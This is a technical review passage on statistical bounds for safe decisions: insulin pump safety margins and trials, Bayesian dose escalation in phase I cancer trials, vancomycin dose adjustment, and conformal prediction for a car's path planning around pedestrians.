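Dosing on the lower bound reduces the chance of hypoglycemia to 5% in both cases, but how much it raises glucose depends on the quality of the forecast. Expected glucose rises by 10 mg/dL with the smaller margin and by 30 mg/dL with the larger one, and with the larger margin the chance of ending above 180 mg/dL is six times as high.

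The example leaves out insulin on board, the insulin from earlier doses that is still working. If the pump gave 0.8 unit and checked again five minutes later, the sensor would still read about 150, and the same formula would allow another 0.8. Repeating doses this way, known as stacking, is a common cause of hypoglycemia. The first dose will still lower glucose by 40 mg/dL, so the correct forecast is 110, and with a margin of 40 the formula allows no more insulin.

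The example also assumes the effect of a unit is known. If one unit might lower glucose by 70 instead of 50, a margin of 40 allows only 0.57 unit. The example also checks glucose at a single moment, although the lowest point may come earlier or later. A bound that holds 95% of the time at each moment will hold throughout a whole afternoon less often. But a real pump soon gets another reading and can reduce later delivery, so a single dose doesn't have to allow for every unexpected change.

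### Fixed margins in marketed pumps

Pumps deliver a slow background flow, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals or high glucose. The first automatic safety features controlled only the basal flow. Medtronic's Paradigm Veo, on sale outside the United States from 2009, stopped this flow for up to two hours when the sensor reading fell below a threshold. Vettoretti and Facchinetti point out that stopping delivery that late can shorten an episode of hypoglycemia but can't prevent it.

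Predictive low-glucose suspend stops insulin delivery earlier, using a forecast. In Medtronic's MiniMed 640G, the user chooses a low threshold T between 50 and 90 mg/dL. The pump suspends basal insulin when glucose is below T + 70 and the model forecasts a value below T + 20 within 30 minutes. With T at 60, these limits are 130 and 80. Delivery can resume after 30 minutes if glucose has reached T + 20 and the forecast has reached T + 40. It resumes after two hours regardless, and then continues for four hours whatever the sensor reads. Medtronic introduced this rule in the earlier pump to prevent ketoacidosis. Tandem's Basal-IQ is similar but can resume delivery as soon as glucose starts to rise, according to *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes*.

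Pumps that only suspend insulin cannot exceed the basal rate the user has programmed. Newer systems can, so they generally cap automatic doses and count insulin on board before adding more. Tandem's Control-IQ, for example, raises and lowers the basal flow, suspends it for predicted lows and gives automatic correction boluses. Vettoretti and Facchinetti describe a safety module from the University of Virginia that reduces the glucose forecast by an amount proportional to the insulin on board, then cuts the basal flow further as the corrected forecast becomes riskier.

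The published rules for these pumps use fixed thresholds and margins rather than statistical bounds. A fixed margin can still work well on average. Shen and Kleinberg measured 30-minute errors of 10 to 13 mg/dL, and with errors of that size, the 640G's 20 mg/dL margin would be roughly a 93% to 97% lower bound. But if the standard deviation rose to 25 mg/dL after hard exercise, the same margin would be only a 79% bound.

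### Trials of predictive suspension

Researchers have tested insulin suspension in patients far more thoroughly than any statistical bound. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found 11 studies, ten of them randomized trials, with 1,130 participants in total. Manufacturers funded five of the studies and gave equipment or other support to three more.

Vettoretti and Facchinetti report a 42-night randomized trial of one predictive algorithm in 127 participants aged four and older. Among adults and older teenagers, 21% of nights with the algorithm included a reading below 60 mg/dL, compared with 33% of nights without it. Among younger participants, time below 70 mg/dL fell by about half.

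Suspending basal insulin is less effective at preventing the most dangerous lows. In a randomized trial of children and adolescents using Medtronic's predictive feature, the number of events below 65 mg/dL fell, but the number below 50 mg/dL did not change significantly. Stopping basal insulin may not be enough to offset a large bolus that is already working. In a simulation where virtual patients took a bolus and then missed the meal, an algorithm that cut basal insulin early prevented only 32 of 90 hypoglycemic events. A lower bound is therefore more useful before a bolus than after it.

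Studies without a comparison group are harder to interpret. In one study of the 640G, glucose stayed above the user's threshold after 83% of suspensions, but in many of those cases it might have done so without the suspension. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* describes 52 suspensions in which ten adults needed no extra carbohydrate. The suspensions lasted 41 minutes on average and none led to hypoglycemia, but selecting cases this way favored good results.

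*Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a meta-analysis, found that Control-IQ reduced time below 70 mg/dL by 0.42 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.81), or about six minutes a day. The reduction was 0.57 points at night. The daytime reduction of 0.22 points was not statistically significant.

### What caution cost these patients

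A more cautious algorithm is not always safer. In 2013, Bruce Buckingham and his colleagues ran a home trial of one that suspended insulin based on a glucose forecast 70 minutes ahead. Vettoretti and Facchinetti report that hypoglycemia occurred on 19% of nights with the algorithm and 26% without it, but average morning glucose was higher with it, at 158 mg/dL versus 125.

The researchers then shortened the forecast to 30 minutes, restarted insulin as soon as glucose began to rise, and stopped the algorithm from suspending insulin above 230 mg/dL. Hypoglycemia occurred on 16% of nights with the revised algorithm and 30% without it. Morning glucose was 144 mg/dL with it and 133 mg/dL without it. Compared with the earlier version, the revision reduced hypoglycemia about twice as much and raised morning glucose about a third as much, although some of the difference may be chance. Longer forecasts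 produce more false alarms, and each one withholds insulin that the patient needs.

In the 42-night trial, which used the same group's algorithm, morning glucose was still high more often with the algorithm than without it. Among participants over 14, it was above 180 mg/dL after 27% of nights with the algorithm and 21% of nights without it. Among those aged 11 to 14, the figures were 42% and 32%. Morning ketones did not rise significantly, and no serious adverse events occurred. In the trial of Medtronic's predictive feature, patients spent more time above 140 mg/dL but about the same time above 180 mg/dL.

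Patients may also override the pump when it suspends insulin as a precaution. With Medtronic's earlier pumps, about half of all suspensions lasted five minutes or less, mostly because the user restarted the insulin. With the 640G, users cut short about a third of suspensions.

### A safety filter with a neural forecaster

Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, replace the fixed margin with one calculated from past forecast errors. Every three minutes, a learned policy proposes a bolus between 0 and 3 units. A neural network then forecasts glucose for the next 30 minutes, assuming that dose is given. The network is a neural ordinary differential equation, which learns how fast the patient's state changes and adds up the changes over time.

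The safety filter reduces the forecast to two numbers. W is a weighted average of the predicted glucose values, with the most weight on the nearest ones. S is the average slope from the current reading to the end of the forecast. A dose passes if

P(W ≥ L and S ≥ −γ) ≥ 1 − α.

Average glucose must stay above a floor L, and glucose must fall no faster than γ, both with high probability. The margins come from the quantiles of past errors, as in conformal prediction.

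If a dose fails, the filter uses bisection to find the largest dose that passes, halving the range at each step. Suppose the policy proposed 2 units in the worked example with a margin of 40. One unit fails because the lower bound would be 60. Half a unit passes with a bound of 85, 0.75 passes with 72.5, and 0.875 fails with 66. Further steps converge on 0.8 units. If no dose passes, the pump gives none. Fixed rules then limit insulin on board, late-night doses, and doses at certain glucose levels and trends.

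When glucose is high and rising, the system skips the forecast test. This avoids withholding a dose when too little insulin is the greater danger, but it leaves only the fixed rules to prevent insulin stacking.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on virtual adults in the UVA/Padova simulator, a model of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for preclinical testing. Each simulation had 30 days of learning and 14 days of evaluation, with the same four meals every day. The comparison included a PID controller, which sets the dose from the size, duration and trend of the gap between glucose and its target, and a controller that plans with a model but has no learned uncertainty. In the table, time above 180 is calculated by subtracting the other two shares from the total.

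| Controller | Time below 70 | Time in range | Time above 180 | Average glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed basal rate and meal boluses | 0.0% | 15.0% | 85.0% | 212 |
| PID | 21.8% | 77.6% | 0.7% | 99 |
| Model-based planning | 23.1% | 75.9% | 1.0% | 101 |
| Safety filter | 8.8% | 83.8% | 7.4% | 124 |

The abstract gives 87.9% for the filter's time in range, which doesn't match the 83.75% in the detailed results.

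The fixed doses avoided hypoglycemia completely but were still a bad treatment. On the Glycemia Risk Index, which uses clinicians' weights for low and high glucose, the fixed doses score 68, PID scores 53 and the safety filter scores 27, where lower is better. These scores are calculated as if all the low time were between 54 and 70 mg/dL and all the high time between 180 and 250. By this measure, the safety filter's extra time above 180 was worth accepting in this simulation.

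Even with the filter, glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 8.8% of the day, or more than two hours, while the usual clinical target for adults is under 4%. The baselines were also weak. The PID controller aimed for 120 mg/dL but averaged 99, so better tuning might have removed many of its lows. Liu and colleagues did not test their policy without the filter, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the statistical bound.

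They also trained the system on two virtual patients and tested it on a third, who spent 88.9% of the time in range and 3.8% below 70. They compare this with 75.1% and 24.8% for PID, but those results are from a different patient. On the third patient, PID achieved 89.3% in range and 10.0% below 70, so the filter reduced hypoglycemia but did not increase time in range.

The design has two weaknesses that calibration can't fix. First, the forecast covers 30 minutes, but insulin in the blood peaks at about 60, so a dose can pass the test and still cause a low after the forecast ends. Second, an average can hide a dip. Predicted values of 90, 80 and 65 average above 70 even though the last is hypoglycemic, and only the slope limit might catch it.

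### Choosing a smaller dose when uncertain

In *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas*, Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2020) estimated uncertainty in the insulin dose instead of in glucose. They trained a neural network to imitate a planning algorithm that had access to the virtual patient's full internal state, but gave the network only noisy sensor readings, past doses and meals. To estimate uncertainty, they generated 47 slightly different doses for each decision by switching off random parts of the network, a method called Monte Carlo dropout.

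Their rule sorts the 47 doses from smallest to largest and picks one according to where glucose lies between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It picks the 5th dose at 81 mg/dL, a tenth of the way up the range, the median at 125, and the 43rd at 169. This amounts to a newsvendor quantile that changes with glucose. The rule weights an excess unit as about nine times as harmful as a missing one near the low end of the range, and reverses that ratio near the high end.

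More uncertainty therefore means a smaller dose when glucose is low. If the sampled doses center on 1.0 unit, the 10% quantile is 0.87 unit with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 0.49 unit with a standard deviation of 0.4. In the upper half of the range, more uncertainty means a larger dose. Chen and colleagues consider this safe because glucose is then far from 70. That is doubtful if glucose is 170 and falling fast after a large bolus, because only the latest reading determines which of the sorted doses is given.

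They simulated 90 days for each of three settings, using a different model of diabetes from the UVA/Padova simulator. In the hardest one, the virtual patients differed from the one in training:

| Controller | Time below 70 | Time in range | Time above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with an estimated patient state | 0.85% | 77.2% | 22.0% |
| Network without uncertainty | 0.45% | 82.6% | 16.9% |
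| Network, average of sampled doses | 0.32% | 85.5% | 14.2% |
| Network, dose chosen by glucose level | 0.04% | 85.6% | 14.4% |

Compared with averaging the sampled doses, the rule removed most of the remaining hypoglycemia with almost no increase in high glucose. For the patient seen in training, it reduced both, and time above 180 mg/dL fell from 13.4% to 8.1%. But all these controllers were given the size and time of meals in advance, which takes away one of the main reasons for needing a bound.

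### Comparing uncertainty methods

Tan and McBeth also compared evidential regression, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian ridge regression as ways of estimating uncertainty on their 25 patients. In evidential regression, the network outputs a full probability distribution in one pass, which accounts for both noise and lack of knowledge. Bayesian ridge regression is a simpler statistical model.

For forecasts 30 minutes ahead, the gap between stated and actual coverage averaged 3 percentage points for the best evidential model. The same network with dropout had a gap of 9 points, and its intervals were too narrow. Like the ensembles described earlier, dropout does not account for the noise in glucose itself. Ridge regression had a gap of 12 points, and its intervals were too wide.

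These figures combine all glucose levels, so they don't establish coverage at low glucose. The closest measure is the share of low readings that each model detected, which was 78% for the network without uncertainty, 87% with dropout and 94% with evidential regression. Ridge regression also reached 94%, but it balanced detection against false alarms less well. Wide intervals can catch more low readings but also cause false alarms, which would lead a pump to withhold insulin.

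In *Incorporating Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability in Personalized Glucose Prediction*, Rodriguez-Almeida, Betancort and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of glucose up to an hour ahead. The 10th percentile could act as a 90% lower bound. They scored it with a form of pinball loss, which doesn't measure how often glucose fell below it. The score improved by 24% when the network received the patient's identity, the date and the time along with glucose readings.

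Even then, only 85% of the median forecasts were within 15 mg/dL or 15% of the measured value, but the international standard they used requires 95%. The test was also easier than real use because they split overlapping stretches of each patient's record at random, so many test cases shared most of their readings with training cases. Performance was worse on a second dataset with a fixed split.

Namazi and Shakeri tested only point forecasts, but their results indicate where bounds are likely to fail. They set each model's alarm to give about two false alarms a day and counted the hypoglycemic episodes it predicted at least 15 minutes ahead. The models generally predicted 67.6% of episodes, but only 49.5% of those that began within 30 minutes after a bolus. The time after a bolus is therefore one of the periods for which a developer should test coverage separately.

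### When the model gets insulin's effect backwards

A more serious problem arises when a pump uses a forecast to compare doses. Namazi and Shakeri simulated pairs of episodes with the same patient, history and meals but different insulin. When they changed the basal rate, six of their seven models predicted the direction of the effect correctly in fewer than 10% of cases, mostly predicting that more insulin would raise glucose. The seventh model could not respond to insulin.

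They had probably learned this from the pump's behavior. Controllers give more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so high insulin goes with high glucose in ordinary records. The correlation between basal insulin and later glucose was +0.45 in the simulated records and −0.93 when the researchers varied the insulin themselves.

Conformal calibration doesn't solve this. A model whose bounds are accurate for the doses that past controllers chose can have badly wrong bounds for a dose they would not have chosen, because the new case is not exchangeable with the old ones. For changes in basal insulin, the typical error in the predicted effect after four hours was 87 to 141 mg/dL across the six models, far more than a 60 mg/dL margin could cover. Some tested rates were four times normal, but the models still led to poor dose choices when the limit was twice normal.

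The bisection search also assumes that the model predicts lower glucose when the insulin dose is higher. If the model predicts the reverse, the filter could approve a large dose and reject a small one. The formula in the worked example avoids this error by fixing insulin's effect at −50 mg/dL per unit. A neural forecaster needs a similar constraint, or training data in which someone has deliberately varied the insulin dose.

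The models did better with boluses, and the best one predicted the right direction in 86% of cases. But the model that was best at choosing doses picked the ideal bolus from 14 options in only 31% of episodes. Always choosing the same option, selected with hindsight, was right in 47.5%.

### From virtual patients to real ones

*Learning Dynamics from Infrequent Output Measurements for Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Control* (2025) describes another controller, which draws plausible patient models from the data and chooses insulin that works for all of them. It kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL in all 100 simulated runs, while a controller with a single model failed in 44. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be up to 3%. In one run, the controller raised insulin before a 7 pm meal, which would be dangerous if the patient skipped dinner.

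*Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) goes further and proves that glucose will stay within set limits, provided that meals and the patient's characteristics stay within known bounds. The simulations had no hypoglycemic events. Like the max-min rule, the guarantee is based on the worst case within the assumed bounds, so it does not cover a meal larger than the assumed maximum.

All the dosing results for statistical and worst-case bounds in this section come from virtual patients, while the trials in real patients tested fixed margins. A simulator can't include every cause of error, such as illness or a faulty sensor, and a controller can look safe because its designers made the same assumptions as the simulator's. Researchers can check coverage on real patients' records without changing anyone's treatment, as Tan and McBeth did. But those records contain only the doses patients received, so researchers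 can't use them to establish what would have happened with a new controller's doses.

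## Setting drug doses in trials and for individual patients

When investigators first give a new cancer drug to people, they have no earlier patients' records to calibrate a bound. In a phase I trial, they test increasing doses to find the maximum tolerated dose, at which a chosen share of patients, often a third, has an unacceptably severe side effect (a dose-limiting toxicity). Most of these patients have advanced cancer and no standard treatment left, so an ineffective dose may waste their last chance at treatment that works.

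The maximum tolerated dose is a fixed property of the patient population, so a bound on it is closer to a confidence limit than to a prediction interval. Nobody observes it directly, so there are no past errors for calibrating conformal prediction. Investigators use a Bayesian model instead.

### Escalation with overdose control

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998), in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, introduced a rule called escalation with overdose control:

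1. Set the lowest and highest doses, the target toxicity rate and a prior distribution for the maximum tolerated dose.
2. Give the first patient the lowest dose, and stop the trial if that patient has a toxicity.
3. After each result, update the distribution with Bayes' rule.
4. Give the next patient the dose x for which P(maximum tolerated dose < x, given the data) = α. A common choice of α is 0.25.

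By the newsvendor formula, setting α = 0.25 means treating a unit of overdose as three times as harmful as a unit of underdose. It does not mean that 25% of patients will have a toxicity. If the target toxicity rate is one third, a third of patients would have one even at exactly the maximum tolerated dose.

*Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) describes a 1999 trial of the drug R115777 with doses from 60 to 600 mg per square meter of body surface. Under the trial's flat prior, the maximum tolerated dose was equally likely to be anywhere in that range. If the first patient tolerates 60 mg/m², this result gives no information about where in the range the maximum tolerated dose lies, so with α = 0.25 the second patient gets 195 mg/m², a quarter of the way up.

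The table shows the calculations for the next update. The toxicity chances in the third column roughly follow a logistic curve on which the lowest dose harms 5% of patients.

| Maximum tolerated dose (mg/m²) | Probability before | Chance of toxicity at 195 | Probability after no toxicity | Probability after a toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–195 | 25% | 75% | 9% | 65% |
| 195–330 | 25% | 20% | 28% | 17% |
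| 330–465 | 25% | 12% | 31% | 10% |
| 465–600 | 25% | 9% | 32% | 8% |

Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the chance of the observed result, then rescaled so that the column adds up to 100%. If the probability is spread evenly within each band, the 25% quantile, which is the third patient's dose, is about 273 mg/m² after no toxicity and 112 mg/m² after a toxicity.

The continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed in *Continual reassessment method* (1990), treats each patient at the current best estimate of the target dose. If the median served as that estimate, the second patient would get 330 mg/m². With the same toxicity curves, the third would get about 430 mg/m² if the second had no toxicity, or 194 mg/m² if the second did. Each of these doses has a 50% chance of being too high. In practice, investigators usually start low and don't skip untested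 doses, so the two methods differ less early on.

Small trials leave a lot of uncertainty under either method. After 33 patients in the R115777 trial, the 95% interval for the maximum tolerated dose ran from 160.5 to 536.1 mg/m². The investigators had raised α from 0.3 to 0.5 during the trial, so the dose for a 34th patient was the median, 328 mg/m².

### Overdoses and underdoses in simulations

In simulations by Babb and colleagues, their rule overdosed fewer patients and caused fewer toxicities than a variant of continual reassessment, and it estimated the maximum tolerated dose with comparable accuracy. Later results are mostly consistent on safety but not on accuracy. In *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* (2025), continual reassessment consistently had the highest overdose rate of the designs tested, by up to 10 percentage points.

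Mozgunov and Jaki (2019), in *Improving safety of the continual reassessment method via a modified allocation rule*, simulated trials of 40 patients with six doses and a target toxicity rate of 33%. Their results imply that overdose control with α = 0.25 caused about two fewer toxicities per trial than continual reassessment. But it identified the correct dose in about 52% of trials, compared with 72% for continual reassessment.

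Overdose control doesn't always reduce overdoses. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2016) compared eleven designs at a target toxicity rate of 20%. The three curves in the table differ in how sharply toxicity rises around the correct dose.

| Toxicity curve | Design | Patients underdosed | Patients at the correct dose | Patients overdosed | Trials choosing the correct dose |
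|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | Continual reassessment | 44% | 47% | 9% | 76% |
| Steep | Overdose control | 40% | 48% | 12% | 70% |
| Moderate | Continual reassessment | 43% | 42% | 15% | 74% |
| Moderate | Overdose control | 23% | 47% | 30% | 57% |
| Shallow | Continual reassessment | 50% | 34% | 16% | 54% |
| Shallow | Overdose control | 24% | 40% | 36% | 40% |

Overdose control gave more overdoses on all three curves, and about twice as many on two of them. The way the researchers set up each method may partly explain this. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe continual reassessment as typically choosing a dose just below the target, which makes it more cautious, while their program for overdose control allowed α to rise during the trial.

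The 25% limit can also fail for a more basic reason. It is an average over the prior, much as marginal coverage is an average over cases. In the worked example, the second dose of 195 mg/m² is certain to be an overdose if the maximum tolerated dose is 150 mg/m². Tighiouart and Rogatko acknowledge that the protection is only "as good as the posterior distribution".

### The cost of caution in a trial

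Low doses in phase I trials reduce the chance of benefit for patients who have few other options. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* cites a review of 460 phase I trials in which 10.6% of the patients assessed responded to treatment.

Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, tested a fixed α of 0.25 in ten scenarios with six possible doses. The fixed α led to slightly fewer toxicities than designs that raised α, but it also treated the fewest patients at the correct dose in every scenario except the two where the lowest dose was correct.

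A cautious trial can also recommend the wrong dose for later patients. *Enhancing Dose Selection in Phase I Cancer Trials* (2024) reports criticism that overdose control is often "excessively conservative" and selects doses too low to work. In *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials*, a related model with a 25% overdose limit tended to stop escalating early and often chose the wrong dose. Choosing the median at the end of the trial doesn't solve this problem. Wheeler and colleagues found that the median tends to overestimate the maximum tolerated dose when α has stayed at 0.25, and it may be much higher than any dose patients received in the trial.

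Avoiding two toxicities among 40 patients is a benefit, but it has to be weighed against a different, wrong dose being carried into later studies in a fifth of trials. The older 3 + 3 design, which treats patients in groups of three and uses only simple counting rules, does not avoid this problem, and it underdosed about half of all patients in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' simulations.

### Later designs and FDA's policy

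One remedy is to start with a small α and raise it toward 0.5 as evidence accumulates. If α rises on a fixed schedule, however, the next dose can go up just after a patient has had a toxicity. Wheeler and colleagues prevent this by raising α only after patients without toxicities:

α = min(0.5, α₀ + (0.5 − α₀) · m/S).

Here α₀ is the starting value, m is the number of patients after the first without a toxicity, and S is the value of m at which α reaches 0.5. With α₀ = 0.25 and S = 12⅔, the values chosen for 40 patients, each such patient raises α by about two percentage points. The rule generally identified the maximum tolerated dose better than a fixed α, but with somewhat more toxicities.

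Mozgunov and Jaki keep the continual reassessment model but penalize toxic doses more heavily. Suppose two of ten patients had toxicities at one dose and four of ten at the next, and the target toxicity rate is 30%. The estimates of 20% and 40% are equally far from the target, so the original rule ranks the doses equally, while the cautious version selects the lower one. At its most cautious setting, this method caused about as few toxicities as overdose control and still found the correct dose in 68% of trials. Most of overdose control's loss of accuracy was therefore not needed to keep toxicities low, though the two methods also used different toxicity models.

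Other designs use preset boundaries for raising and lowering the dose, which makes them easier to run. One, *BE-BOIN*, accounts for toxicities that appear late. On average, it overdosed 3.9 fewer patients per trial than a comparable version of continual reassessment and was 3.4 percentage points more accurate. It did worse when the highest dose was the correct one, choosing it in 68% of trials, compared with 87% for the continual reassessment version.

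FDA has gone further and questioned the goal of finding the highest tolerable dose. Shah's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* gives the mission of the agency's Project Optimus as "to reform the dosing paradigm in oncology drug development". The older approach assumes that higher doses work better, which is reasonable for drugs that kill dividing cells. But Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that some newer targeted drugs have such low toxicity that a trial may never reach a maximum tolerated dose.

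In August 2024, the FDA issued final guidance on choosing a dosage before applying for approval, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products*. In its announcement, FDA (2024) warned that waiting until after approval may expose many patients to a dosage that is poorly tolerated or does not provide the greatest benefit. According to Pink Sheet's *Cancer Drug Dosage Optimization Starts With US FDA Meetings Early In Development*, the guidance keeps the draft's recommendation to compare several dosages in a randomized, parallel-group trial. Such a trial can correct an overcautious phase I choice only if it includes a higher dosage.

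### When one dose does not suit everyone

A single maximum tolerated dose can also be wrong for nearly every patient. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a trial of naptumomab estafenatox with a target toxicity rate of 20%. Overall, six of the 39 patients (15%) had a dose-limiting toxicity, which looks safe. But the dosing model did not account for the type of cancer. Four of the 11 patients with kidney cancer had toxicities (36%), compared with two of the 28 with lung or pancreatic cancer (7%). The doses were therefore too high for the patients with kidney cancer and too low for the others, although these numbers are small.

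For some drugs, doctors can adjust the dose for an individual patient by measuring the drug's concentration in the blood. A common example is vancomycin, an antibiotic for serious infections. Exposure to vancomycin is the area under the curve of blood concentration over 24 hours, and the usual target is 400 to 600 mg·h/L. Lower exposure may let the infection persist, and higher exposure raises the risk of kidney damage.

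Once drug levels are steady, exposure equals the daily dose divided by clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug per hour. A population model predicts clearance from characteristics such as weight and kidney function, and the prediction is then corrected using the individual's measured drug levels.

Suppose the model forecasts a clearance of 4 L/h with a standard deviation of 30%, so 2,000 mg a day would give an exposure of 500. A blood level then suggests a clearance of 3 L/h, with an error of 17%. Averaging the two estimates on a logarithmic scale, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, gives 3.2 L/h with a standard deviation of 15%. At that clearance, 2,000 mg would give an exposure of about 620, so the doctor should lower the dose to 1,600 mg to bring the exposure to 500.

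The interval must fit inside the window on both sides:

lower bound ≥ 400 and upper bound ≤ 600.

Changing the dose multiplies both bounds by the same factor, so if the upper bound is more than 1.5 times the lower one, no dose can keep both within the target range. The table shows three levels of uncertainty for a dose chosen to target 500.

| Standard deviation | 90% interval for exposure | Chance below 400 | Chance inside the window | Chance above 600 |
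|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 305–819 | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| 15% | 391–640 | 7% | 82% | 11% |
| 10% | 424–589 | 1% | 95% | 3% |

Only the last interval fits. With a standard deviation of 15%, the doctor should measure the drug level again soon, because another measurement can narrow the interval and changing the dose can't.

The patient still needs a dose in the meantime, and the choice depends on whether overdosing or underdosing would be worse. At 30% uncertainty, aiming for 400 instead of 500 lowers the chance of exceeding 600 from 27% to 9%, but raises the chance of falling below 400 from 23% to 50%. It may be better to keep the higher dose and check the level early if the infection is life-threatening, and to use the lower dose or a different antibiotic if the patient is stable but has failing kidneys.

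All of this depends on the model's stated uncertainty being correct. If the standard deviation is really 20% when the model gives 10%, the 90% interval contains only 59% of outcomes, and the chance that exposure falls in the window is 69% instead of 95%. Average bias and typical error, two common measures of a forecasting model, don't show whether its stated uncertainty is correct. A hospital can check how often measured drug levels fall within the forecast intervals, separately for patients with stable and changing kidney function, but this doesn't directly test the intervals for exposure, which the model calculates from those levels.

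### Why past dosing records mislead

Hospital records contain many doses and outcomes, but clinicians chose each dose to suit the patient. Patients with poor kidney function usually get less vancomycin, so the records include few of them who received a high dose. As with the insulin models, an interval calibrated on these records may miss the actual outcome more often than intended for a dose that clinicians would not normally give such a patient.

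The same problem affects comparisons between treatments. Dünger and colleagues give the example of comparing proton and photon radiotherapy. If one group receives chemotherapy more often, its side effects may come from the chemotherapy instead of the radiation.

Verhaeghe, Jonkers and Van Hoecke (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Dose-Response Models with Continuous Treatments*, correct the calibration step by giving more weight to cases with unusual doses. The weight of a case is

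w = 1 / π(dose | patient),

where π is the probability density of that dose for a patient with those characteristics. The method then takes a weighted quantile of the calibration errors instead of counting each error equally. The new case also gets a weight, which the method places on an infinite error because the true error is unknown.

Suppose the calibration set contains 100 similar patients, of whom 90 received a low dose and 10 a high one. Each low-dose patient has a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11, and each high-dose patient has a weight of 10, so each group has a total weight of 100. A new patient at the high dose adds another 10, which is 4.8% of the new total of 210. This is just under 5%, so a 95% bound is still finite. If only five of the 100 had received the high dose, the new patient would have 9.1% of the weight and the bound would be infinite.

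Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size. By the standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the 100 cases in the first example carry about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones.

These weights give coverage averaged over the whole range of doses. To get closer to coverage at each dose, Verhaeghe and colleagues also multiply each weight by a factor that shrinks as the recorded dose gets further from the dose being evaluated. This requires a separate calibration for every dose, which is practical when a drug comes in a few fixed doses.

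The method makes several assumptions:

- The records include everything that influenced both the dose and the outcome.
- Every kind of patient had some chance of receiving every dose in the range.
- New patients resemble the recorded ones, apart from their doses.
- The probabilities π are correct.

The first assumption is doubtful in a hospital. A doctor may lower a dose because a patient looks frail and never write that down, and reweighting cannot correct for a reason missing from the records. The last assumption is also a problem because π usually has to be estimated, and the exact guarantee then no longer holds.

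Verhaeghe and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, since nobody can observe how a real patient would have responded to a different dose. Each scenario had 50 datasets of 5,000 cases, with every test case evaluated at 40 doses. When doses depended strongly on patient characteristics, methods that ignored this dependence lost coverage, while the weighted methods kept it. The basic weights often made the intervals too wide, and their coverage varied considerably between datasets. The weighted version that favored similar doses adapted better to each case. In another setup, from an earlier study, ordinary conformal prediction reached its target coverage without correction.

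The reported coverage is an average over all 40 doses, so it doesn't show that the intervals met the stated aim of coverage at each dose. The weighted intervals became infinite where the data contained almost no similar patients at a given dose. An infinite interval can be too cautious if the model predicts well there, but only new data at that dose can show whether it does. A randomized comparison of doses supplies such data. The investigators know the probability of assigning each dose and can make it the same for every patient, so no hidden factor can influence who receives which dose.

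## Planning a car's motion around bounds on what others will do

A drug dose can be based on one or two bounds, but a car needs bounds on where every nearby road user will be at many moments over the next few seconds, and its path has to satisfy all of them.

The usual design has four stages. Sensors locate the road users, and a model forecasts each one's path. The car then surrounds each forecast position with a region that should contain the true position with a stated probability, and it looks for a path that stays outside these regions. Conformal prediction can set the size of the regions. The error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions, and the k-th smallest error in the calibration set is the radius of a circle around the forecast position.

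### From forecasts to a safe path

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, gave this design a guarantee that covers a whole drive. They combine it with model predictive control, in which a car plans several seconds ahead, carries out only the first step of the plan, and then plans again. The method has five steps:

1. Record many examples of road users moving through a scene. Train the forecasting model on some of them and keep the other n for calibration.
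2. For each current time and each future time, calculate the forecast error on every calibration example. If there are several pedestrians, use the largest error among them.
3. Divide the allowed failure probability δ by the number of time steps T, and take the k-th smallest error, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ/T)⌉. This is the radius C for that pair of times.
4. While driving, forecast everyone's path and find the best path that stays at least the safety distance plus C away from every forecast position.
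5. Carry out the first step of that path, observe where everyone is now, and return to step 4.

The guarantee is

P(the car keeps the safety distance at every step from 1 to T) ≥ 1 − δ.

The proof of the safety guarantee uses only the regions one step ahead. If a pedestrian is within C of the forecast position, and the car is at least C plus the safety distance from that position, the two are at least the safety distance apart. There are T such regions during the drive, each with a miss probability of at most δ/T, so the chance of any miss is at most δ. The regions further ahead help keep the car out of positions from which it has no safe next step. The theorem assumes that the planner finds a path every time and that nobody reacts to the car.

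In the first experiment, a simulated robot moved among three pedestrians for 20 steps of an eighth of a second, with δ = 5%. After calibration on 2,000 examples, the regions calculated at the start contained all the pedestrians' later positions in 498 of 500 test cases. Replanning at each step gave more direct paths than following the first plan to the end.

The second experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator, with four pedestrians at an intersection. In each run, the car drove for 30 seconds and replanned twice a second, looking five seconds ahead. It broke the safety distance in one of 100 runs, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 4.7%. A planner that had to choose the whole 30-second path at the start could not find one.

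The driving experiment departed from the theorem in several ways. The drive had 60 steps, but calibration data were limited, so the researchers divided δ by 30. The allowed failures over the full drive therefore add up to 10% instead of 5%. They also used the smallest radius they had found for each forecast distance, and they let the planner relax the safety constraint so it would always have a solution. The single failure in 100 runs suggests that the regions were larger than necessary, but the experiment did not test the guarantee itself.

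### The cost of many time steps

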